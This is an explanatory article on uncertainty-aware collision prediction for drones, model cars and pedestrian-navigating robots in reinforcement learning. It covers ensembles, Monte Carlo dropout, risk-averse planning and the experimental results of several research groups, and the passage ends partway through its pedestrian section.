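# Uncertainty-aware collision prediction for mobile robots and vehicles in reinforcement learning

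## Collision predictors and how they express doubt

Uncertainty-aware collision prediction is a technique for robots and vehicles that learn from experience to avoid collisions. A neural network takes the robot's sensor readings and a possible movement, and outputs the probability that the movement ends in a collision. The technique also estimates how reliable that probability is. When reliability is low, the robot slows down, steers away, brakes or asks a person for help. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) combined these parts on a small drone and a model car in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*. Other groups then tried the idea among pedestrians, in simulated traffic and on drones flying among obstacles.

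Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A program observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a score, and over many trials it shifts towards the actions that scored well. In model-based reinforcement learning, which Kahn and colleagues used, the program learns to predict the results of its actions and plans with those predictions. A robot that learns from its own experience has to collide to learn how to avoid collisions, and unlike losses in a video game, those collisions can cause damage.

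In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) flew a hobby drone with a cheap, replaceable hull into things 11,500 times to train it, in 20 indoor environments and over 40 hours of flight. In a narrow hallway, the trained drone averaged 115 metres before a collision, compared with 96 for people steering by the same camera image. In a corridor with glass doors, it averaged only 28 metres, compared with their 84. Few robots are this cheap to break. Kahn and colleagues proposed that the robot should have its early collisions at low speed and go fast only where its predictions have become reliable, which requires some way of measuring reliability.

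### The collision predictor

A collision predictor takes current sensor data, such as a camera image, and a planned sequence of actions, such as the next few speed and steering commands. The network turns these into a single number z, the logit, which can take any value. The logistic function converts the logit into a collision probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 means 50%, a logit of −3 about 5%, and a logit of 3 about 95%.

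Labeling the training data takes almost no manual work, because the robot logs its images, its commands and any collision, which a bumper switch or an accelerometer can register. Kahn and colleagues cut this log into overlapping slices as long as the planning horizon and labeled each slice 1 if it contained a collision and 0 otherwise. With a horizon of four steps and a crash at step 20, the slices that start at steps 16 to 20 get a 1 and the earlier ones get a 0.

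Some predictors use other labels. Gandhi and colleagues labelled the start of each flight as safe and the end as dangerous, and discarded the middle. Their network did not take an action as input. It predicted only whether it was safe to go straight ahead, and the drone steered by comparing the predictions for the left and right parts of the image. *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025) describes a predictor trained with a widened safety margin, so that near misses also count against a movement. *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (2026) replaces the collision label with clearance, the distance between robot and obstacle. Clearance labels are easier to obtain and are available even for movements that the robot never made.

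Training adjusts the network to lower a penalty called cross-entropy. If the network outputs a collision probability p, the penalty is −ln p for a slice that ended in a collision and −ln(1 − p) for a safe slice. Just before a crash, an output of 5% gives a penalty of 3.0, while an output of 95% gives 0.05. If a hundred slices look the same to the network and ten of them end in a crash, an output of 10% gives the lowest total penalty. A well-trained predictor's output therefore already reflects chance, meaning how often a familiar-looking situation ends in a collision.

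The robot uses the predictor inside model-predictive control, which means it plans a short way ahead, executes only the first step, and plans again from a new image. Each time, the planner runs every candidate movement through the predictor. It adds a penalty for falling short of the task (flying too slowly, say) to the predicted collision probability multiplied by a collision penalty, and chooses the candidate with the lowest total. Kahn and colleagues gave their drone 190 straight-line candidates at various angles and speeds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) used 11 motion primitives (a fixed set of short movements), each with a different heading.

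This arrangement makes the network's underestimates of risk especially harmful, because a planner that searches for the lowest predicted cost will tend to choose the movements where they occur.

### Why a single network gives no warning

A trained network always produces the same logit from the same image and commands. A predicted collision probability of 2% may be based on hundreds of similar clear corridors in the log or on no similar examples, and the output doesn't show which. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warned that people often misread such outputs as the model's confidence. A network can output a probability near 0 or 1 for inputs far from its training data, without evidence to support it.

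*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common class of networks can make extremely confident predictions far from the training data. The units in these networks output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function within each. An input that is scaled up without limit eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there the logit changes linearly and, unless its slope is zero, goes to plus or minus infinity, which drives the probability to 1 or 0. The theorem does not apply directly to camera images, because pixel values have a maximum, so for a robot with a camera it is only a reason to suspect overconfidence.

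An obvious repair is to give the network a second output for its own variance. Take a network that predicts a quantity y, such as the distance to a wall. It outputs a best guess f and a variance σ², and training lowers

(y − f)²/(2σ²) + ½ ln σ².

A larger σ² shrinks the first term and raises the second. For any kind of input, their sum is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error on training examples of that kind, so the network learns where its training data are noisy. But as Kahn and colleagues pointed out, nothing in training has pushed σ² up for inputs unlike the training examples, so it may be small there.

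The word "uncertainty" covers two things. Aleatoric uncertainty, or data noise, remains however much data the robot collects. Lütjens and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who may turn left or right, which the robot can't determine from any number of past observations. Epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty, comes from having too little relevant data, and more data could remove it. It would rise if the robot encountered a pedestrian on a type of vehicle that never appeared in training.

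Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, measured both kinds of uncertainty in networks that estimate depth from photographs. They used a learned variance for the noise and Monte Carlo dropout, explained below, for the model uncertainty. Training on the full set instead of a quarter of it cut the dropout variance from 7.73 to 2.78 but barely changed the learned variance, which went from 0.506 to 0.485. When they tested the network trained on the full set on an unrelated set of indoor photographs, the dropout variance rose to 4.87 and the learned variance fell slightly to 0.461.

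The separation was less clean for pixel classification. When a network trained on street scenes was tested on indoor ones, the dropout variance grew nearly ninefold, but the noise measure also rose, from 0.111 to 0.264. A collision predictor is also a classifier, so this result is probably the more relevant one.

### Bootstrapped ensembles

If one network cannot reveal its own ignorance, several might do so by disagreeing. The recipe for a bootstrapped ensemble is short:

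1. From a log of N slices, draw N slices at random, returning each one before drawing the next. Some slices turn up several times and others not at all.
2. Start a new network from fresh random weights and train it on this resample.
3. Repeat both steps until there are B networks.
4. In use, feed the same image and the same planned actions to all B networks. Take the mean of their outputs as the prediction and the standard deviation as the uncertainty estimate.

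The chance that all N draws miss a given slice is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 37% for large N, so each network trains on about 63% of the distinct data. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) found that resampling made results worse in their experiments, and that random starting weights and a random order of training examples gave enough variety. They therefore trained every network on all the data, and they recommended five networks as a default.

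Later work partly supports them. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, split the disagreement within bootstrapped ensembles into the shares due to resampling and to randomness in training. Resampling contributed 11% as much as training randomness on a standard set of 50,000 small images, and 66% as much on a set of 900 photographs of skin lesions. Robots that learn from a few minutes of driving also have small data sets, so resampling may matter more for them than the image benchmarks suggest. This is a guess, because the skin-lesion networks, unlike the others, also relied on features from an already trained model.

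### Monte Carlo dropout

Training B networks and running them all on board takes time and memory. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network to produce a spread of outputs. Dropout is an older training technique that sets each unit to zero with some fixed probability, perhaps 0.2, on every pass through the network, so that no unit comes to depend too heavily on particular others. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani left it on. They ran the same input through the network T times, zeroing a new random set of units each time, and used the mean of the T outputs as the prediction and their variance as the basis of the uncertainty estimate. They also showed that this procedure approximates Bayesian inference, which keeps a distribution over possible functions instead of choosing a single best one.

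In one demonstration, they used a network trained to read handwritten digits. They rotated an image of a 1 in twelve steps and made 100 passes at each step. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the middle images, the outputs for different digits overlapped heavily, so a single pass could give "5" a high probability even though the 100 passes together showed that the answer was close to arbitrary.

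Dropout takes little computation to train but can be slow to run. Kendall and Gal reported that 50 passes through their large vision network often made it 50 times slower. Small collision predictors slow down less, and Gal and Ghahramani thought that as few as ten passes could give a reasonable estimate. Kahn and colleagues combined dropout with an ensemble, drawing each sample from one network under one random dropout mask. They used 50 networks in simulation and five on the real robots, which had to decide in real time.

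### Agreement, disagreement and a worked example

Both methods rest on the same reasoning. Where training data are plentiful, the penalty pushes every network, or every thinned-out version of one network, towards the same answers. Where data are scarce, nothing enforces this agreement, so the output depends on the network's starting weights, the subsets of the data it trained on, or which units are switched off, and these differ from one sample to the next.

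Take five networks and two images, with the same planned movement in both cases. The logits are invented.

| | Familiar corridor | Strange corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Five logits | −3.2, −2.9, −3.1, −3.0, −2.8 | −6.5, −0.5, −4.0, 1.0, −5.0 |
| Mean logit | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.14 | 2.81 |
| Probability from the mean logit | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Probability from the mean plus one standard deviation | 5.4% | 45% |

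The two movements are equally safe if judged only by the mean. The spread is twenty times larger in the strange corridor, where one network predicts a 73% chance of collision and another predicts 0.2%. The last row shows Kahn and colleagues' adjustment, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean logit before converting the sum to a probability.

They measured the spread on logits because the logistic function can shrink the disagreement almost to nothing when the probabilities are low. Shifting all five of the strange logits down by 6 leaves their standard deviation at 2.81, but the five probabilities all fall below 1% and their standard deviation is under 0.3 percentage points. Lütjens and colleagues instead took the mean and variance of the probabilities.

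Neither method guarantees disagreement on unfamiliar input. The networks in an ensemble usually share an architecture, a training method and a log, so they can all make the same mistake. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show this on a synthetic curve that wiggles sharply at one end and has almost no noise there. The usual safeguards against overfitting smoothed out the wiggles, so the ensemble's prediction there was plainly wrong, yet its estimate of model uncertainty stayed low. Resampling does not fix this, because a resample contains only data from the log. If the robot has never encountered a glass door, no network in the ensemble has trained on one, and all of them may treat the view through it as open floor.

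Jain and Bates proved that the bootstrap estimate converges on the correct Bayesian value, but only if the amount of data grows without limit and the network can represent the truth exactly. Neither condition is assured with a short log of crashes. For dropout, Gal and Ghahramani found that the spread kept growing with distance from the data for one common type of unit but levelled off for another, so a design choice made for other reasons can limit how much the spread grows on unfamiliar inputs. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating all such estimates as lower bounds on uncertainty. A large spread is then good evidence that the input is unfamiliar, but a small one is much weaker evidence that it is familiar.

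### Needless alarms and missed collisions

An uncertainty estimate can fail in two ways. It can raise a needless alarm, which is caution over a movement that would have ended safely. It can also lead to a missed collision, which is a collision that happened, or would have happened, because the estimate did not trigger enough caution to prevent it. Even a perfect novelty detector would make both errors. It would raise needless alarms at harmless new things, such as a poster on a wall, and it would miss some collisions in surroundings that the robot has seen many times.

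Somebody has to choose how much spread triggers the alarm, and a lower threshold misses fewer collisions but causes more false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 movements would end in a collision. At one threshold, the alarm goes off for 8 of those 10 and for 99 of the 990 safe movements. Lowering the threshold catches one more collision but adds 198 false alarms, for a total of 297. Even at the higher threshold, 99 of the 107 alarms are false, because collisions are rare.

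Researchers often compare signals using the AUROC, which does not require choosing a threshold. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes it as a standard measure for robot failure monitors. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. It does not account for how rare dangerous cases are, so a signal with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms.

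Needless alarms do more damage while a robot is still learning. If it avoids all unfamiliar situations, it gathers no data about them, and its uncertainty never falls. Kahn and colleagues suspected that overly pessimistic estimates were one reason their cautious drone ended up flying slower than necessary. Overly optimistic estimates lead to the high-speed crashes the method is meant to prevent.

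An alarm must also come early enough for the brakes to prevent a collision. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) compares ways of setting the alarm threshold for robots that carry out learned tasks. Thresholds chosen to cap the rate of false alarms were higher than thresholds calculated separately for each time step, and the resulting alarms tended to come when a failure was already under way.

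## A quadrotor and a model car that slow down when unsure

Kahn and colleagues raise the predicted collision risk gradually as the networks' predictions diverge, instead of setting a threshold for an alarm. The planner weighs that risk against speed, so the robot moves slowly where the networks disagree and speeds up as they come to agree. The researchers designed this mainly for the training period and tested it on a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), a real quadrotor, and a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car.

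### The risk-averse estimate

For each candidate movement, the ensemble and its dropout masks produce a set of logits with mean m and standard deviation s. A planner that ignored the disagreement would use L(m), where L is the logistic function. Kahn and colleagues used the risk-averse estimate instead:

P = L(m + λs)

The engineer chooses a λ of zero or more. At λ = 0 the disagreement has no effect, and a larger λ makes the robot more cautious. Adding λs to a logit multiplies the odds of a collision by e^(λs). With λ = 1, the spread of 0.14 in the earlier example's familiar corridor raises the odds by 15%, and a spread of 2 raises them more than sevenfold.

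Computing the spread from the logits keeps disagreement visible at low probabilities. The logistic function would shrink it there, because its slope at probability p is p(1 − p). Adding a spread to a probability can also give an impossible value. For example, a mean of 70% plus a standard deviation of 40 points is 110%.

Even on logits, the effect of disagreement depends on λ. In the earlier version of the strange corridor with all five logits shifted down by 6, the mean is −9 and the spread is 2.81. The risk-averse estimate is then 0.2% for λ = 1, 3.3% for λ = 2 and 36% for λ = 3. So an ensemble can disagree strongly and still leave the robot at nearly full speed if its average collision prediction is low enough.

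### From risk to speed

The planner multiplies the risk-averse estimate by a collision penalty and adds the task cost, which measures how far the movement falls short of the desired velocity. Kahn and colleagues made the collision penalty proportional to the square of the speed, like the energy of an impact.

A simplified case shows how this slows the robot. Suppose the robot only chooses its speed v, the target speed is v*, and the risk P stays the same whatever the speed. With a squared task cost and a penalty weight c, the planner minimises

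(v − v*)² + cPv².

The derivative is 2(v − v*) + 2cPv, and setting it to zero gives

v = v*/(1 + cP).

The table shows this calculation for v* = 1.6 m/s, c = 5 and a mean logit of −3, first when the networks agree closely and then when they disagree.

| λ | Risk, spread 0.14 | Speed (m/s) | Risk, spread 2 | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 0.05 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 0.27 | 0.7 |
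| 2 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 0.73 | 0.3 |

Where the networks agree, the extra caution costs almost no speed. Where they disagree, λ = 2 cuts the speed to about a quarter.

These numbers and the squared task cost are illustrative, although 1.6 m/s was the real drone's target speed. Kahn and colleagues used the unsquared distance from the desired velocity. For a robot already heading the right way, the quantity to minimise is then (v* − v) + cPv², and the best speed is 1/(2cP) or v*, whichever is lower. With c = 5, the robot keeps its full 1.6 m/s until the risk passes about 6% and then slows abruptly, to 0.4 m/s at a risk of 27% and 0.1 m/s at 73%. The unsquared distance therefore acts more like a risk threshold than the squared one does, although nobody sets that threshold directly.

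Neither version stops the robot. Even when a collision is certain, the squared version sets a speed of 1.6/6, or about 0.27 m/s. This is useful for a robot that has to learn from contact, but it also means the method makes some collisions gentler without preventing them.

The actual planner had more freedom than the simplified case allows, because it scored complete movements with different directions and speeds, each with its own mean and spread. The robot could therefore steer towards a side where the networks agreed instead of slowing down. A slower movement also covers less ground within the planning horizon, which can reduce the predicted risk. The real drone's 1.5-second horizon covered 2.4 metres at 1.6 m/s, but only 0.6 metres at 0.4 m/s.

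### Driving, adding data and retraining

In each round of training, the robot makes a batch of runs under the current predictor and adds them to a log of all earlier runs. Kahn and colleagues then train the networks on fresh resamples of the whole log. At first the networks disagree about nearly everything, so the robot moves slowly and its collisions are mild. Training on those collisions brings the networks into agreement, and the risk-averse estimate falls wherever they agree that the way is clear.

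The networks were small, with two layers of 40 units each. They took as input the planned commands and a greyscale image, 16 by 16 pixels for the drones and 32 by 18 for the car. Each network output a single probability that a collision would occur at some point within the horizon. Separate probabilities for each time step would have let the planner penalize a collision according to the speed at that step, but Kahn and colleagues found that the single probability worked equally well over such short horizons.

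### The simulated drone and two controls

The simulated drone had to fly forward at 0.5 m/s in a space containing a cylinder with a 20-centimetre radius. It planned 1.2 seconds ahead. The ensemble had 50 networks, and dropout switched off each unit with a probability of 0.2. Each experiment consisted of 20 iterations of 20 flights, and Kahn and colleagues ran every setting with five random seeds, for a total of 2,000 flights per setting.

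With λ = 0, the drone came close to its target speed by the end but had high-speed collisions during training. With a positive λ, it had fewer collisions, at lower speeds, but learned more slowly. At the largest values of λ, it still fell short of the best performance after all 20 iterations.

Kahn and colleagues tested whether any added pessimism would have the same effect, since a drone that flies slowly everywhere also crashes slowly. They replaced λs with a constant, the same for every image and every movement. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and made the drone worse at its task. A constant of 100 made training much safer but greatly reduced performance. On the logit scale, 100 turns practically every movement into a certain collision, so the planner can no longer distinguish a clear path from a blocked one and can only fly slowly. The better trade-off between safety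 and performance therefore depended on the extra caution varying from case to case.

The constant 10 failed even though it multiplies the odds of a collision by about 22,000. If it still didn't slow the drone before its crashes, the mean logits in those cases were probably well below −10. Such severe overconfidence would explain why a moderate constant didn't help.

The second control left out the uncertainty and raised the collision penalty. This did not reduce collisions or significantly affect final performance, so the original penalty was not simply too low. The formula above suggests why. If the mean logit before a crash is −8, a predicted risk of 0.03%, raising c from 5 to 50 lowers the speed only from 1.60 to 1.57 m/s, because the penalty multiplies that small risk. With c still at 5, a spread of 4 and λ = 2 would raise the logit to 0 and lower the speed to about 0.5 m/s.

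The ensemble's spread differs between places, but it also shrinks during training as data accumulate, while a constant does neither. Part of the benefit could therefore have come from starting cautiously and relaxing later, which a fixed schedule might do just as well without an ensemble. A constant that shrank from one iteration to the next would have tested this. Kahn and colleagues concluded, plausibly, that the estimate was responding to the drone's surroundings, but their two controls don't rule out this other explanation.

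### The real drone

The real drone, a Parrot Bebop 2, had to fly past a single obstacle at 1.6 m/s using one camera. The ensemble had only five networks here, with a dropout probability of 0.05. The planner looked ahead three steps of half a second each. Every experiment began training from the same six flights by a human pilot, four successful and two ending in a crash. Five iterations followed, each with five flights from four starting positions. Kahn and colleagues ran the experiment five times with λ = 0 and five times with λ = 2.

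With λ = 2, the drone had substantially fewer collisions while learning than the drone that ignored uncertainty, and the difference was largest at high speeds. But it took longer to approach the target speed, and its final performance was worse and fell short of what the task demanded.

Most of these "collisions" may not have involved contact. A pilot took over whenever a crash looked imminent, and each intervention counted as a collision. That was sensible with expensive hardware, but it made the count depend on the pilot's judgement. A pilot has to decide earlier at high speed, so some interventions may have interrupted flights that would have cleared the obstacle. If so, the count was probably inflated more for the drone without the uncertainty term, which flew faster.

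In the example run that Kahn and colleagues illustrate, the cautious drone flew slowly in the first iteration and did not hit the obstacle. In the second it flew faster and collided, and in the third it passed the obstacle at high speed. The higher speed in the second iteration means that the estimated risk had fallen before the predictions were good enough to justify the drop. The method is prone to missing collisions in this way, because a few slow, successful flights can make the networks agree about a situation while their predictions for higher speeds are still wrong.

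A single static obstacle is also a narrow test of how the drone handles unfamiliar situations. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the task is relatively simple, but note that the drone had to learn it from real flights and camera images alone. After the first flights, nearly everything the drone saw was the same obstacle from another angle. The experiment therefore tests caution early in learning and provides little evidence of how a trained drone would respond to something new.

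### The model car

The car provides cleaner data on collisions, because Kahn and colleagues let it crash at full speed. Switches on its front bumper registered each impact. The car started without human demonstrations. Its task was to drive at 1.2 m/s in any direction without hitting the obstacle or the side walls. The planner chose among 49 curved paths at various speeds, over a two-second horizon. A run ended at a collision or after five seconds. Each experiment had ten iterations, which gave about 15 minutes of driving. Two experiments used λ = 0 and two used λ = 1.

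During training, the car with the uncertainty term had 13% fewer crashes at speeds above 0.6 m/s than the car without it, and it reached similar speeds. By the end of training, both versions completed almost 70% of their runs without a collision, so the term did not make the trained car any better at avoiding obstacles.

A difference of 13% from two repeats is weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the ordinary car had 100 fast crashes in total and the cautious one had 87. If crashes were independent events, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 14, slightly more than the 13 in this example. A car that makes a few hundred short runs is unlikely to have enough fast crashes to show whether the difference is real. The simulation is better support for the method because it used five seeds, a range of settings and controls.

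The car also used λ = 1, while the drone used λ = 2, so the car's weaker effect could be due to the lower λ, the different vehicle or chance. The experiments don't distinguish between these.

### Why the cautious drone stayed slow

Kahn and colleagues offer two explanations for the real drone's shortfall, one of which is a lack of exploration. The planner always chose the movement with the lowest estimated cost, and nothing rewarded it for trying uncertain movements that might be better. The drone may have avoided fast flight past the obstacle because the log contained few examples of it, and so settled into the best routine it had tried, a slow one, when better ones were available. They suggest adding exploration that is optimistic but still careful.

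The other explanation is that the uncertainty estimates were too high. The networks' predictions would then have differed even in situations well covered by the log, and more exploration would not have helped. If someone had flown the drone fast past the obstacle a few dozen times and added the flights to the log, the slow routine should have disappeared under the first explanation and persisted under the second. Kahn and colleagues did not report such a test.

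The small size of the ensemble lends some support to the second explanation. A standard deviation calculated from five independent, normally distributed values is typically off by about 35%, compared with 10% for fifty. Dropout adds more samples, but those from the same network differ little because only one unit in twenty is switched off. Setting λ = 2 doubles the error in the spread before it reaches the planner. The drone slows down unnecessarily when the estimated spread is too large and may crash when it is too small. Kahn and colleagues warned that the few networks a robot can run often give inaccurate estimates.

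Lütjens and colleagues later addressed the exploration problem by favouring high uncertainty early in training and penalising it only afterwards. They also dropped the link between uncertainty and speed, because slowing down is not always safe.

### Later predictors from the same group

The Berkeley group behind these experiments kept working on learned collision prediction, but for several years its main navigation systems left out the uncertainty term. The first of these systems appeared the same year in *Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Computation Graphs for Robot Navigation* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017). It was a model car that always drove at 1.2 m/s and chose only its steering, so the rule that lowers speed could not apply. The "computation graph" is a general scheme that covers both networks that predict future events and networks that predict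 future reward. In simulation, predicting collisions gave faster learning and a better final result than predicting reward.

After four hours of training, the car averaged 52.4 metres between crashes in the real corridors of a university building, which had tight turns and glass walls. The median was 29.3 metres, and random steering averaged 3.4 metres. The car could collect many collisions with little human help because it backed up and continued by itself after each one. A person had to step in only when it flipped over, about once every half hour. The paper proposes that future robots should seek out novel places to learn faster, whereas the earlier method made the robot more cautious in such places.

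*Composable Action-Conditioned Predictors* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2018) extended the predictor from collisions to several events at once, such as heading, speed and position in the lane. A user could then change the robot's task without retraining by changing the weights on these predictions. The method did not use uncertainty about the predictions to choose actions.

The best-known successor is BADGR, the Berkeley Autonomous Driving Ground Robot (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020). The 17-kilogram wheeled robot wandered semi-randomly outdoors and collected 42 hours of data, 34 in urban surroundings and 8 off-road. One network used a camera image and a planned sequence of commands to predict collisions, bumpy ground and the robot's future position. In the urban test, the robot reached its goal in all 25 runs. Off-road, it learned from experience that it could drive through some tall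 grass, which a planner using laser range measurements treated as an obstacle.

BADGR had no uncertainty term, which might have mattered in one of its experiments. The researchers trained the robot in one area and moved it to another, where it collided on every trial. After they added three hours of data from the new area, it reached the goal on every trial. A version trained on the full 42 hours also drove successfully in three places it had never visited. The group thus handled unfamiliar surroundings by collecting more, and more varied, data instead of making the robot more cautious. This works only if the robot can tolerate collisions, which the paper explicitly assumes. In towns, the researchers counted a nearby obstacle on the laser scanner as a collision, to avoid damaging property, so many of the recorded collisions involved no impact. They name policies that are "cautious in novel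 environments" as a way to reduce how often a person has to rescue the robot.

*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) predicts disengagements, the moments when a person takes over from the robot, instead of collisions. The robot learned to drive on pavements from 17.4 kilometres of data with 1,926 disengagements, about one every nine metres. It relied on the person walking behind it for caution, and the predictor again had no uncertainty term.

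None of these papers compares versions with and without the uncertainty term, so its omission is not evidence that it had failed. Their goals were different, and their robots could survive mistakes or had someone watching over them. The group also returned to the idea. In *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) added ensembles and dropout to the collision predictor from the computation-graph work, this time to decide when a model car should ask for help.

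*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) also used an ensemble to control speed, in this case while training a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast off-road. Each network predicts a distribution of future rewards for an action, rather than a collision probability. The method pools these distributions and scores the action by the average of its worst outcomes, for instance the worst tenth. If a single network predicts that the car may roll over, that prediction falls in the worst tenth and lowers the score, even when the overall average stays high. A speed limit starts low and rises only as the scores for faster driving improve.

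On a real figure-eight course, this car failed twice during training, while a standard learner failed four times. None of the car's failures happened above 2 m/s, but two of the standard learner's did. The car also reached a higher final speed, 3.32 m/s compared with 2.92 m/s. These counts are too small to prove much, but the simulated experiments are larger, with five training runs per setting, and they address the question that the constant-caution control left open. On flat ground, the full method averaged 69 rollovers per training run, compared with 122 without the model uncertainty and 108 without the rising speed limit. On bumpy ground, the averages were 100, 165 and 152. Raising the speed limit gradually therefore reduces rollovers, and the ensemble's uncertainty estimates reduce them further.

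The cautious car also ended up faster than the standard one, whereas the cautious drone of 2017 had ended up too slow. Evidently, caution during training does not have to reduce final performance. Stachowicz and Levine suspect that a network that experiences fewer failures has more capacity left to represent ordinary driving. Their result does not carry over directly to robots that use cameras, because the car sensed its own motion and the direction of the next checkpoints but received no images. The experiments therefore tested unfamiliar movement rather than unfamiliar sights.

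Other groups have since applied similar ideas to larger vehicles. Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2024), in *SALON*, describe an off-road robot that learns within seconds of driving which ground it can cross, and avoids terrain unlike any it has experienced. According to *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (2026), it adjusts its route costs and speed using the variance of its predictions. Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026), in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, made a full-size off-road vehicle slow down near hazards when its future motion was hard to predict. Their method estimates noise rather than model uncertainty. They found a direct penalty on uncertainty hard to tune, because uncertainty about the vehicle's motion is always large at high speed and is harmless in an open field. They therefore counted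 it only where it could make the vehicle break a safety limit, for instance by sliding into an obstacle, rolling over or overloading the suspension. Kahn and colleagues' cost partly does this already, because it uses the spread of collision predictions rather than of motion in general, but their robot would still slow down in an open field if the field looked strange enough for the networks to disagree.

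## Robots moving among pedestrians

The obstacles stood still in nearly all of the experiments so far. Pedestrians move, often in response to the robot, so the same manoeuvre can be safe with one person and cause a collision with another. Lütjens and colleagues adapted Kahn and colleagues' method to pedestrians in 2018. Their simulated robot steers away from situations where its networks' predictions differ. The predictions differed widely when the sensor data were corrupted, but not noticeably more than usual when the pedestrian stopped cooperating.

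### A predictor with memory

The simulation contained one robot and one moving obstacle representing a pedestrian. The robot received the pedestrian's position, velocity and radius directly rather than from a camera, along with the position of its own goal. A single observation gives little indication of where a pedestrian is about to turn, so the predictor was a recurrent network, which processed recent observations in order and retained information from earlier ones. It also took in the robot's past actions and the candidate movement.

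For each of the 11 headings the robot can choose from, five networks make 20 passes each, with dropout switching off 30% of the units at random. The planner computes a mean M and a variance V from the resulting 100 collision probabilities. Drawing the 100 samples took 32 milliseconds on average on a small rented cloud computer, which is fast enough for a moving robot.

The planner then picks the heading with the lowest cost:

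cost = 200V + 25M + 2T

T is the time the robot would need to reach its goal in a straight line after the movement. Suppose the direct heading has a mean collision probability of 2%, a standard deviation of 0.2 (so V = 0.04) and T = 5. Its terms for variance, mean collision probability and time add up to 8 + 0.5 + 10 = 18.5. A detour with the same mean, a standard deviation of 0.05 and T = 7 has a total of 0.5 + 0.5 + 14 = 15, so the robot takes the detour. Without the variance term, the totals would be 10.5 for the direct heading and 14.5 for the detour, and the robot would take the direct heading.

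Adding the variance as a separate term can make the total penalty exceed that of a certain collision, which cannot happen with Kahn and colleagues' risk-averse estimate. If a fraction q of the samples predict a certain collision and the rest predict certain safety, the mean is q and the variance is q(1 − q), so the first two terms come to 225q − 200q². That equals 25, the penalty for a certain collision, when q is one eighth. For any larger q short of 1, the planner rates that heading as worse than one on which all 100 samples predict a crash. With 11 headings available, there will usually be a better one than either, but a boxed-in robot could choose the heading on which every sample predicts a crash.

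### Why the weight on uncertainty starts negative

The weight rises linearly from −50,000 at the start of training to 200 at the end. A negative weight rewards variance instead of penalizing it. At the start, a heading with a variance of 0.01 earns 500 points, twenty times the penalty for a certain collision, so the robot goes wherever its networks disagree most. The weight stays negative for the first 99.6% of the rise, although the robot's attraction to disagreement weakens as the networks come to agree and the variance shrinks.

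Lütjens and colleagues did this to keep caution from stifling exploration, a problem that may have held back Kahn and colleagues' drone. Averaging 100 samples adds to the problem because it removes much of the randomness that might have led the robot to try something else. Early in training, the networks' collision predictions contain no information, so the robot chooses its actions by the time to the goal and drives straight at it, hitting whatever stands in between.

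The schedule was tested with a static obstacle that blocked the way to the goal. When the obstacle was close to the starting point, a robot with a constant weight got stuck with a policy that led to a collision in 80% of runs. With the rising weight, the robot learned a better policy after five training sessions on average. When the obstacle was further away, both versions learned to avoid nearly all collisions. So the schedule helps when the robot has to discover an evasive movement that initially looks unattractive.

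The schedule also assumes that crashes are harmless. Kahn and colleagues wanted a robot's early collisions to be gentle, but a real robot that sought out the movements it was most uncertain about would collide hard. The schedule makes sense for training in simulation, before the robot operates around people.

### Four kinds of corrupted observations

In a simple demonstration, Lütjens and colleagues trained a small network only on obstacles to the robot's right and then placed one on its left. For headings that led into the new obstacle, the network predicted a collision only sometimes, so its predictions were useless there. But the variance was high for those headings, so a planner that penalises variance turns away from them.

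For the main experiment, they trained the recurrent networks with a cooperative pedestrian and then corrupted the observations by adding random errors, dropping 20% of the observations, hiding the velocity, or hiding the position. The random errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 m for position and 0.5 m/s for velocity. The robot had encountered none of these corruptions in training. They measured overall uncertainty by summing the variance over the 11 headings and averaging the sum over 20 sessions of 50 runs.

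The variance of a set of probabilities is at most about 0.25, when half are 0 and half are 1, so this sum over 11 headings can be at most about 2.75. The third column below shows how close each condition came to that maximum. The fourth converts the average variance per heading into a standard deviation. The last compares collisions with those of an otherwise identical robot whose variance weight was zero.

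| Condition | Summed variance | Share of the maximum | Spread per heading | Collisions against the robot that ignored uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes | 0.363 | 13% | 0.18 | About equal |
| Sensor noise | 0.820 | 30% | 0.27 | Fewer |
| Dropped observations | 1.93 | 70% | 0.42 | About equal |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | 50% | 0.35 | Fewer |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | 88% | 0.47 | Fewer |

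The estimate detected corrupted data. It rose in all four conditions by far more than its reported standard deviations, which were at most 0.14.

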